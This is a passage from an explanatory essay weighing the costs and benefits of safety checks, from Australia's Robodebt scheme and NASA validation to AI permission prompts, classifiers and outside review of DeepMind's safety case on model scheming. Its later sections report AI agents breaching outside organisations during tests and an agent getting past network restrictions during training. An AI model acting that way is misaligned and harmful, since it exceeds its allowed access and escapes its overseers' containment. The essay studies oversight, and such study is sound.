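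Accounts differ on the savings claimed for the scheme. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives $1.5 billion over five years for the package of measures that included it, while Eureka Street says the scheme was meant to raise $1.7 billion. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister read out the inquiry's estimate of what the scheme cost instead. The table adds a later legal settlement, the second of two. All amounts are in Australian dollars.

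| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected savings | $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion |
| Cost of building, running, suspending and winding back the scheme | $971 million |
| Estimated savings achieved | $406 million |
| Net cost in the inquiry's 2023 report | $565 million |
| Second settlement | $475 million, or up to $548 million with legal and administrative costs |

With the second settlement, the net cost comes to more than $1 billion.

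Some reports give a much higher total. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which seems to include refunds and debts that the government cancelled before anyone paid them. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* says the scheme recovered $1.76 billion, but The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered just over $750 million, from 381,000 people. The $1.76 billion is probably the value of all the debts, paid or unpaid. Adding the $112 million in compensation from the first settlement and the full cost of the second gives $2.4 billion.

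Recipients suffered losses that these totals don't measure. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

Review also looked unattractive because officers' time cost money and every finding that somebody owed nothing reduced the scheme's expected revenue. According to Eureka Street, the scheme demanded money from 526,000 people who did not owe it. At a hypothetical $500 per case, checking all their cases properly would have cost $263 million, less than half the net cost in the 2023 report. But it would also have shown that much of the projected revenue did not exist.

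Under Robodebt, the government removed human review and changed how it calculated debts at the same time, so the case does not show the effect of removing review alone. An officer told to accept averaged income would have approved the same false debts. The old checks protected people because officers had to look for evidence outside the system, not simply because a person signed off the result.

### Software that approves actions

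AI developers are also replacing human approval with automated checks. Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, was designed to ask its user before actions such as editing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93 per cent of these requests.

If nearly all the agent's requests are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them, so that approval rate does not show that users were careless. Judging their care would require knowing how many of the few dangerous requests they approved. But frequent harmless requests give people little reason to read the next one closely, much as long uneventful drives make a robotaxi monitor less attentive.

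Auto mode passes many of these decisions to another AI model. In Anthropic's tests, that model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for users, so these results don't show whether the software catches more than they do. The company does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review where a mistake could do serious damage.

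The time saved is easier to estimate. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and the user spends ten seconds on each request. At $60 an hour, the user's time costs $33 a day, and the agent sits idle whenever the user is away. At Anthropic's error rate, the software would wrongly block the agent about once a day.

Another approach is to limit what the agent can reach, so that fewer of its actions need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that confining the agent to certain files and network connections cut approval requests by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. This reduces the user's work without relying on a person or software to recognise a dangerous request.

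Human approval was never practical for conversations with a model, because reviewing a million of them at five minutes each would cost $5 million. Anthropic instead uses classifiers, programs that check users' messages and the model's replies for dangerous content such as help with making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the costs of an early version, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports those of its successor.

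| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless conversations refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra cost on a hypothetical $10 million computing bill | $2.37 million | about $100,000 |
| Wrongly refused per million harmless conversations | 3,800 | 500 |

Most of the saving in computing came from screening every conversation with a lightweight check and sending only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing. This works like reviewing the riskiest 200 letters, and it has the same weakness, because conversations that the first check wrongly passes never reach the classifier.

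In 2025, someone trying to cut costs could have argued for removing Anthropic's safety layer because it added nearly a quarter to the computing bill. A year later, removing it would have saved only about 1 per cent. Engineers can sometimes eliminate most of the extra cost and inconvenience of a safety layer while keeping it in place. However, Anthropic was measuring its own product, and a low rate of false refusals does not show how many dangerous conversations get through.

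### Do people and software miss the same errors?

An organisation can also use software alongside a human reviewer. As with redundant sensors, the benefit depends on how much their errors overlap:

Errors both miss = person's miss rate × share of those misses that the software also misses

Suppose a person misses 20 per cent of errors and a program misses 40 per cent.

| Share of the person's misses that the program also misses | Errors both miss |
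|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 40%, as when their errors are independent | 8% |
| 70% | 14% |
| All | 20% |

If the program misses everything that the person misses, it adds nothing, even though it catches 60 per cent of errors when tested alone.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses the independent case to argue that developers should not dismiss an AI safety checker merely because it misses many hazards. Software does not get tired, so it may catch things that a tired person misses. This is a good argument against judging a checker by its accuracy alone. But the 8 per cent figure is a calculation that assumes independence, not a measurement. Radpour also warns that the greatest danger comes when people defer to a wrong answer from the AI.

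*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of research papers, using assessments by 45 scientists. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4 per cent of the time, a human and an AI 5.1 per cent, and two AI reviewers 20.9 per cent. A person and an AI therefore seem to notice largely different things, while a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. The study compares the criticisms reviewers made, so it is only indirect evidence about the errors they both missed. It also covers research papers rather than the output of AI systems. An AI reviewer may be more likely to overlook the same problems as an AI author, particularly if both use the same model.

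People may also read less carefully when they know software has already checked the work. If the person in the example now missed 50 per cent of errors instead of 20, the person and the software together would miss 20 per cent (0.5 × 0.4), even if their misses were independent. The organisation would be paying for both and catching no more errors than the person used to catch alone.

An organisation could reduce this effect by having the person record a judgement before seeing the program's. This takes more of the person's time than checking only what the program has flagged, so it is likely to be one of the first steps cut when the queue grows.

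### The case against relying on review

Ben Green, a researcher on government technology, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use in decisions, and he argues that people often cannot do what these policies expect. They tend to defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Requiring oversight can do harm because it makes a poor algorithm seem safe enough to use. It also lets the agency and the company that sold the system blame the person overseeing it.

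Later evidence partly supports him. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Where the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, a reviewer who can overrule it may therefore add errors as well as remove them. The value-of-review formula leaves out these added errors. In the letters example, if the reviewer also spoiled one correct letter in 200, each causing $500 of harm, reviewing all 1,000 would add almost $2,500 of harm.

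These experiments mostly tested people who used an AI's advice to make a decision, which differs somewhat from checking finished work. A reviewer with time, outside evidence and the authority to reject the work may do better. The Australian welfare officers had all three before Robodebt, although no figures show how often they were right.

Finding an error also helps little if nobody corrects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but the agents usually did not act on it. In 31 per cent, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong, yet no response removed the error. The study left out runs in which the agents caught a mistake and recovered, so it does not show how often such checks work. An AI model classified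 the cases and may have misjudged some. The results do show that a run can fail even after a problem is flagged, so the "share caught" in the formula should include only errors that somebody then fixes.

Green would still have people oversee the algorithm, but he wants agencies first to justify using one and to produce evidence that the overseers can do the job. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. These steps move some of the cost of review to the start of a project, which delays the savings.

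A firm can estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches by slipping outputs with known errors into the reviewer's normal queue. If the reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate is 60 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, reviewing 200 such outputs costs $1,000. Someone also has to remove any that the reviewer approves before they take effect.

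## Independent validation and the cost of delay

A reviewer who works for a product's manager may find it hard to hold the product back. Independent validation gives the review to outsiders. They usually do it just before a launch or a major change, so it can delay everything that follows.

Validation checks whether a product does what its users need. Engineers often pair it with verification, which checks whether the product meets its written requirements. *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* (Hunt, 2012) gives a standard three-part definition of independence. The assessors form their own technical judgement, an organisation separate from the developers decides what to test, how and when, and the money typically comes from a central budget, although some projects pay for the work directly.

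Developers who misunderstand how people will use a system usually write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. If their tests miss 20 faults, the same team might find two of them by testing again, whereas outsiders might find ten. Outsiders also have less reason to hope for a pass. Hunt says developers want to show that the software works, while independent testers try to break it.

A launch can go ahead even after an independent team finds a serious fault, so the team needs the authority to stop it or direct access to somebody who has that authority. The team also needs time to learn the system, because outsiders know it less well than its builders do.

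### Why validation is easy to cut

Independent testers appear to repeat work that the developers have already done. Hunt says most project teams consider their own testing sufficient and don't recognise what independence adds. Validation also tends to come last, so if development overruns by four weeks and the launch date stays fixed, testing is cut by four weeks.

The fee is rarely the main expense, because a product that is waiting for approval earns nothing:

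Cost of delay = weekly margin × weeks of delay

In an invented example, a company expects a new product to earn a margin (revenue minus running costs) of $2 million a week.

| Arrangement | Assessors' fee | Weeks the launch waits | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of validation after development | $150,000 | 6 | $12 million |
| Validation cut to two weeks | $50,000 | 2 | $4 million |
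| Assessors start during development | $200,000 | 1 | $2 million |

When six weeks of validation come at the end of development, delaying the launch costs 80 times the validation fee. Cutting validation to two weeks saves $8.1 million, but only $100,000 of that comes from reduced testing. Starting validation early saves even more without cutting any tests, because the assessors examine each part as the developers finish it and only a final check delays the launch. However, the company has to hire the assessors sooner, and they may have to repeat some tests when the design changes.

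The formula can overstate the cost of delay. If the product will sell for three years whenever it launches, a six-week delay means the company earns the same margin six weeks later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that costs about $3 million, not $12 million. The company loses the full $12 million only if sales end on a fixed date, and it could lose more if a rival launches first and keeps the customers. The formula should also count only the weeks that validation adds to the schedule. If the company's factory needs another four weeks anyway, six weeks of testing delay the launch by two.

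Validation delays a launch by six weeks if the assessors find nothing, and by six weeks plus repair time if they find a dangerous fault, so it looks worse when it succeeds. If launching with such a fault would cost $200 million, six weeks of validation are worth their full cost when the chance of finding one is above about 6 per cent. If validation starts early, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough.

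### NASA's attempts to measure the return

NASA set up its independent verification and validation programme in 1993, after an inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and a National Research Council report recommended changes. Hunt put its budget in 2012 at $25 million to $30 million a year.

Several researchers have tried to calculate the return on spending for independent validation, including Dabney, Barber and Ohi (2004) in *Estimating direct return on investment of independent verification and validation*. A direct return counts money saved on repairs but not lives or missions saved. Analysts take the faults the independent team found, estimate what the project would have paid to fix them later, and compare the saving with the cost of the team. Dabney and colleagues later used COCOMO II, a model that predicts the cost of software based on its size and other features.

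The answer depends heavily on how fast repair costs rise. A NASA conference paper led by Stecklein, with Dabney among its authors, estimated the cost of fixing an error in a project's requirements at each later phase:

| Phase in which engineers find the error | Cost of fixing it |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 |
| Manufacture | 7 to 16 |
| Integration and testing | 21 to 78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

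An analyst who assumes that errors would have surfaced in operation can use a multiple of 29 or 1,500, and this choice changes the calculated return about fiftyfold.

The analyst also has to guess when somebody else would have found the fault. Hunt uses a rule of thumb in which a fault that costs 1 to fix at the start costs 10 in ordinary testing and 100 once the product is in use. He assumes independent validation costs 30 per cent as much as developing the software, so if writing one line costs one unit, validating 1,000 lines costs 300 units. At the top of the range he uses, the independent team finds ten faults in those 1,000 lines.

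| Faults that would otherwise have reached users | Repair costs avoided | Saving per unit spent |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| Five, with the developers' tests catching the rest | 550 | 1.8 |
| None | 100 | 0.3 |

Hunt warns that most studies assume all the faults found by independent validation would otherwise have reached users. This is hard to believe, because developers run their own tests to catch such faults. Published returns vary widely as a result. Hunt cites estimates of 2 to 10 times the investment, and a 2008 NASA study that reported values from 1.5 to 12 and found no common method for calculating them. He finds Dabney's approach interesting but hard to use for predicting a future project's return.

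NASA's validation facility made a much larger claim in 2006, when it said that $19 million of work had brought a benefit of $1.6 billion. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the calculation. The facility weighted each of 2,239 problems by how much more it would have cost to fix once the system was in use, giving problems in the requirements a weight of 200. It then multiplied its $19 million by the average weight, which was 83.

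But 83 is the ratio of late repair costs to early ones. To work out how much each dollar of validation saved, NASA would also have needed the dollar cost of an early repair. If early repairs averaged $1,000, finding the 2,239 problems would have saved about $184 million. The $19 million was also one year's spending, while the problems had accumulated over several years. According to the essay, the ratio of 83 would fall to less than 3 if the developers had caught each problem one phase later.

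The programme may still have been a good investment despite the faulty arithmetic, because preventing one accident on a crewed spacecraft could be worth more than all the repairs. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) studied the space shuttle's flight software, which NASA released in 22 versions, and reaffirmed the value of independent validation. They also found that some of the usual measures of finding and fixing faults do not suit software with many releases.

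A better test would give similar work to teams with and without independent validation, so that nobody had to guess what would have happened without it. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes a NASA-funded study like this, but the study compared only two development groups, so a difference in the programmers' skill could look like an effect of validation.

NASA's rule *SWE-141* requires independent verification and validation on the agency's most critical projects and on others that senior officials select, rather than leaving the choice to each project's business case.

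### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office oversees realistic trials of new weapons and reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He estimated that this would save more than $300 million a year.

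GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines what happened next. The table gives the number of authorised civilian posts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
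| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the original staff differ. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of them were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time of the order. The cut to 30 removed between 63 and 76 per cent of civilian staff or posts, depending on the starting figure.

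If the whole saving came from eliminating 96 civilian posts, each would have cost more than $3 million a year, so most of it must have come from elsewhere, probably including the contractor support that Hegseth also ended. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter in which members of the two armed services committees asked who had produced the estimate and what analysis supported it, and complained that the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation. By May 2026, the testing office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its work.

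The number of weapon programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with fewer programmes, the number per authorised post rose from about two to nearly six, then fell to about four as staffing partly recovered. Staff told GAO they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know. The loss of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

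Those staff had just lost many of their colleagues, so they had reason to emphasise the damage. GAO itself concluded that the office had less capacity, though it also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any weapon had reached troops with an undetected fault. Such faults would be hard to find because the office that looks for them has fewer people.

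There is a reasonable argument for a smaller office. *Test subject* reports that former officials agreed weapons testing needed reform, and that some saw promise in the reorganisation because so many layers of testing already existed. But the military services do much of that testing themselves, on weapons they want to buy. The office was created partly because of concern that the services were not testing their weapons adequately, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted when it first objected to the cuts.

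In the military, delay also creates a risk for troops, who have to fight with an old weapon while they wait for a new one. Hegseth has said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But faster delivery helps troops only if the new weapon works, and the Pentagon needs tests to find that out.

The lawmakers' letter also objected to the removal of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. Without these reports, the public has less evidence about whether expensive weapons work or whether the cuts have made testing worse.

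#### Faster approval for military AI

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in law. The strategy also calls for the military to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and directs officials to measure deployment speed. Hegseth wrote, without estimating either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its users or developers intend.

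The board cannot waive tests that Congress has written into law, but some fast-track programmes fall outside the test office's formal mandate. The Pentagon's middle-tier route skips some of the usual steps for buying weapons, and only 15 of its about 110 programmes were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. AI-enabled weapons bought this way might therefore get little independent testing, though GAO did not report how many of the programmes use AI.

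The test office's *2025 Annual Report* says the department needs significant and sustained investment in facilities for testing new technologies, including AI. Meeting a 30-day target would require preparing many tests before a model arrives, which will be harder for a smaller office.

### Testing time at AI developers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its most powerful models, compared with about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can repeat thousands of known checks overnight, but people still need time to think of dangers that nobody has listed and to investigate surprising results.

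Testing itself became a source of danger in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

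OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got past network restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader halt to training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

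The known effect of these pauses is lost time. Their financial cost is the margin lost on later models, which depends on whether the pause delayed their release and whether competitors gained customers in the meantime. Multiplying a company's weekly revenue by the number of weeks would overstate this cost, because the company can keep selling its existing models while it stops training new ones.

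Halting external evaluations also carries a safety risk. Stopping a badly contained test protects outsiders immediately, but the company then learns less about what its models can do, and those models may become more dangerous if training or deployment continues during the halt. With better containment, the company would not have to choose between the two risks.

### What outsiders found in DeepMind's safety case

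Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need to be able to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and to understand its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both abilities.

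*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found. Each worked about one day a week for three months, so the whole review took roughly four months of one person's time. At a hypothetical $15,000 a month, it would have cost about $60,000, or 3 per cent of the cost of one week's delay in the product example.

The reviewers praised the safety case for its clarity and openness but found that it left out information they needed to judge it:

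| Question | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| What counts as severe harm? | The safety case had no definition, so the reviewers set their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion |
| What is the system? | It was unclear whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
| Who will use it? | "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
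| How long does the argument hold? | The case did not explain what change in the model's behaviour would make it invalid |
| Did DeepMind use it to approve the model? | The published documents did not make this clear |

How long the argument holds matters because developers want their models to become more capable. A model that better understands its situation is more useful, but that understanding weakens a safety argument that depends on the model lacking it.

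The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's assumption that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from it that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty code sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change got through ordinary controls and caused the damage without anyone having to hide anything.

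The CrowdStrike outage is a strong counter-example to DeepMind's assumption. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can fail but not how often someone trying to cause harm would get past them. DeepMind labelled its support for the assumption "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short argument by analogy.

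The reviewers found a questionable assumption at the centre of the argument, using little more than the published documents. This does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind, which may have had answers in unpublished documents. They also admitted that one of their methods, a formal way of weighing the evidence, produced results that were not directly useful. Google had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in April 2026, so the review came too late to delay or stop the launch.

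### Who pays, who sees the evidence and who can stop a release

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Illinois SB 315, by contrast, puts audits of AI developers into legislation.

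An evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the next contract. Public funding does not fully solve this problem. The defence secretary oversees both the Pentagon's test office and the department whose weapons it checks, and he was able to cut the office. Congress responded by requiring him to request enough money for the office to do its job. An independent fund that all developers pay into could protect AI evaluators in a similar way, particularly if developers could not choose their own evaluator.

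Embedded evaluators could help most by getting access to evidence. DeepMind's reviewers could not see which teams would use the model or which hazards the company had analysed, whereas someone working inside the company could ask for both. The evaluators would still need permission to publish their findings, including those that embarrass the company. If an auditor reports only to a board committee, the company may learn something useful, but customers and the public have to trust the company to act on it.

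Embedded evaluators and external auditors can stop a release only if someone gives them that power. A company can honour a voluntary commitment to be audited, receive a bad report and launch anyway. Legally required audits are harder to abandon, but they would prevent a launch only if the law also forbade release without a satisfactory audit or let a regulator act on a bad one. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can come to treat risk management as an end in itself, separate from any reduction in risk, and this could easily happen with audits that cannot change a decision.

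Giving evaluators a veto creates the opposite problem. They would share the blame for a release that went wrong but lose nothing from a delay, so they might ask for more tests than the risk justified. They could also hold back a product that would have prevented more harm than it caused.

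## How to tell protective friction from waste

People who can demand a safety check without being held up by it themselves have little reason to demand only useful ones. Any organisation that has existed for a while probably has some checks it could do without, so a manager who complains about them may well be right. It is hard to choose which to remove, because a useless check and a valuable one can have the same record of nothing going wrong.

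### Safety clutter

In 2018, the safety researchers Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker used the term "safety clutter" for useless friction, meaning procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. According to Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues in *Safety clutter* (2026), the 2018 paper describes three ways clutter arises. Organisations do the same thing twice, apply a rule where it isn't relevant, or specify a simple precaution in so much detail that it becomes a burden. Clutter then accumulates because adding a safety task is easier than removing one, since accidents and audits regularly prompt additions but few occasions prompt removals.

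In *How to reduce safety clutter*, a 2023 Safety Labs by Slice interview, Drew Rae describes a subcontractor's worker who had to attend five inductions before starting on a site. The client and the contractor each had a general induction and a project induction, and the site had its own. Each organisation had to show its auditors that the worker had attended.

Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, describes a mine where workers filled in a risk-assessment card before every task. When he asked staff how they knew the cards worked, they said that people were filling them in. He went through about 8,000 cards from one month and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about a broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, and the worker did the job anyway.

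*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) offers a reason why firms keep such cards. Safety work is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as an audit or an induction, while the safety of work is the prevention of injury. Prevented injuries are very hard to measure, so organisations use evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan add that safety work may be necessary even when it prevents no injuries, because a firm that cannot convince clients and regulators that it does enough may lose the chance to do business.

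The paper divides safety work into four kinds, according to *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post that objects to the division. Social work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated work proves it to outsiders, administrative work sets and follows rules, and physical work changes the workplace. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed safety professionals for *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* and found that they concentrated on the first three kinds and often could not state an objective for their tasks.

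Regulators may demand less paperwork than firms believe. Rae says companies have often told him that a regulator wants a certain document, and the regulator has then told him it doesn't.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The 2018 paper pooled observations from many research projects on ordinary work, but Rae says the team never ran a project specifically on clutter. Raheemy and colleagues studied clutter directly, through discussions with 29 construction safety experts and about 200 hours with crews on 11 sites. One person said an online risk form took 45 minutes, partly because many of its steps did not apply to the job. Another described a permit that needed signatures from four departments, only one of which had relevant oversight. In health care, PSNet's *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023) summarises a survey in which British and Australian staff complained of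 paperwork, duplication and routine scheduled visits to patients.

These studies record what people think of safety work, and Raheemy and colleagues say they did not measure whether any activity prevented injuries. Someone who fills in a form every morning knows how long it takes but may never see an accident it prevents.

Clutter might also do harm by taking up supervisors' time and making workers cynical about every rule. Provan said in a talk that clutter makes organisations less safe, and that workers in controlled trials voluntarily took more precautions once the burdensome tasks were gone. He gave no figures, and he runs a safety consultancy. Rae, his co-author, says the harm from clutter is the part with the least evidence. The Construction Safety Research Alliance plans field experiments in its *Decluttering Safety* project to measure what happens when firms remove clutter.

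Provan also gives an example of a confident judgement that was wrong. Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea wanted to scrap its risk cards because they were in English, which the workers did not speak. He found that a supervisor was sitting down with ten or twelve workers at a time, asking each one about the job and writing the answers on their cards. The cards were useless to the workers, but they gave the supervisor a reason to have this conversation, which Provan called the best of its kind he had seen in 20 years.

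### Lean production and the right to stop the line

The central idea of lean production, a way of running factories that began at Toyota, is to remove waste. Waste is work that uses resources without adding anything the customer values, such as waiting or unnecessary steps. Raheemy and colleagues reproduce a table that gives double-checking as an example of an unnecessary step. By lean production's definition, a backup sensor that has never had to act also looks like waste.

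Toyota lets any worker on the assembly line interrupt production. Someone who sees a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that stretch of the line, the line stops. Stopping the line leaves many people idle, but it keeps the same fault out of the next hundred cars.

An inspector at the end of the line adds time to every car, while the cord adds almost none until somebody finds a fault. A company that copies lean production by cutting inspectors and spare time, but discourages workers from pulling the cord, has removed one protection without gaining the other. According to research that Raheemy and colleagues cite, lean programmes can increase time pressure and the risk of injury when firms do not protect workers' well-being. The cord also depends on a worker seeing the fault, so it would not help with a hidden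 defect in a forklift's stop system.

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, argues that nobody can avoid trading safety against output. *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) describes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people divide limited time and effort between preparing an activity and doing it, and can't maximise both. In one example, an air traffic controller shortens a radio message from 4.7 seconds to about 3. At more than 700 transmissions an hour, saving even one second on each frees the radio for about 11 minutes each hour. The shorter message leaves out the words confirming that the controller has identified the aircraft and cleared its route, but a less crowded frequency may also make flying safer.

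Hollnagel considers such trade-offs normal and necessary. He complains that people expect workers to be efficient until something goes wrong, then say they should have been thorough. This is a fair criticism of many accident investigations, but a manager still has to decide which shortcuts to allow. Two of the shortcuts he lists are assuming that somebody else has already checked the work and assuming that somebody else will check it later. If two checkers rely on each other in this way, neither looks properly.

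### Six questions to ask before removing a layer

Provan suggests three tests for any safety activity. The organisation should know what the activity contributes, have feedback that gives it confidence in that contribution, and find that everyone involved agrees. These tests are useful, but a firm also needs to ask whether its safety layers depend on each other and what happens if its judgement is wrong.

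#### Which accident does the layer prevent?

If nobody can describe an accident and explain how the layer would stop it, the layer is a candidate for removal.

The answer can mislead when a layer has several uses, as with Uber's second operator, who took notes but could also watch the road. Dunham's *Failing to check the box* cites a study of pre-task risk cards, *Should We Cut the Cards?*, which lists five things firms hope one card will do: help to plan the work, make people more careful, teach them, collect information about hazards and show that the firm has been diligent. The 8,000 cards at Provan's mine plainly failed to collect information, but someone would have had to watch people work to find out whether the cards made anybody more careful.

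#### How often has the layer faced a demand, and what did it catch?

A safety layer that catches a serious fault every month is easy to defend. If a layer has caught nothing, it may be unable to catch anything, there may have been nothing to catch, or it may have discouraged people from doing something dangerous, as a locked gate does.

Hollnagel quotes a 1931 book's account of a saw operator who lost his thumb pushing a board past the blade by hand instead of with the stick provided. He had done this more than 1,500 times without injury. By the rule of three, 1,500 safe cuts are consistent with a risk as high as one in 500 per cut.

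#### When did someone last test it with a planted fault?

A planted fault is an error or danger that testers create on purpose to see whether the layer responds. It can show whether a layer that has caught nothing had nothing to catch or doesn't work. If nobody has tried this, the firm knows very little about the layer, however long it has been in place.

A pass can mislead if the planted fault is easier to spot than a real one, or if staff know the test is coming. The testers also have to leave the layer in working order, which the contractors at the Buncefield fuel depot failed to do.

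#### Does another layer give the same protection, and would one cause disable both?

Suppose two independent alarms each miss one danger in ten. Together they miss 1 per cent of dangers, and removing the second would raise that to 10 per cent. The second still looks barely worth having, because the first catches 90 per cent of dangers and the second catches only another 9 per cent. If the alarms share a power supply or a computer, the second may add much less protection.

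Each alarm also looks redundant as long as the other exists. If two managers each remove a different one for that reason, no protection remains. The firm therefore has to repeat the assessment after every removal, using only the layers that are left.

#### Who gains from the removal, and who bears the risk?

A manager who would save money by removing a safety layer, and would not be hurt in an accident, has an incentive to doubt the layer's value. In the forklift example, the firm bears only a fifth of the loss.

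The people at risk can be wrong too. Factory workers who bypass interlocks are often the ones who would lose a hand, but they save time every day and may never have seen an accident. Safety staff have the opposite bias if their jobs depend on the check. A firm can't rely on experts to agree, either. Provan asked about 150 safety staff at one organisation to rate about 25 of its safety activities, and more than half of the activities got a neutral response.

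#### Can the firm restore the layer before anyone gets hurt?

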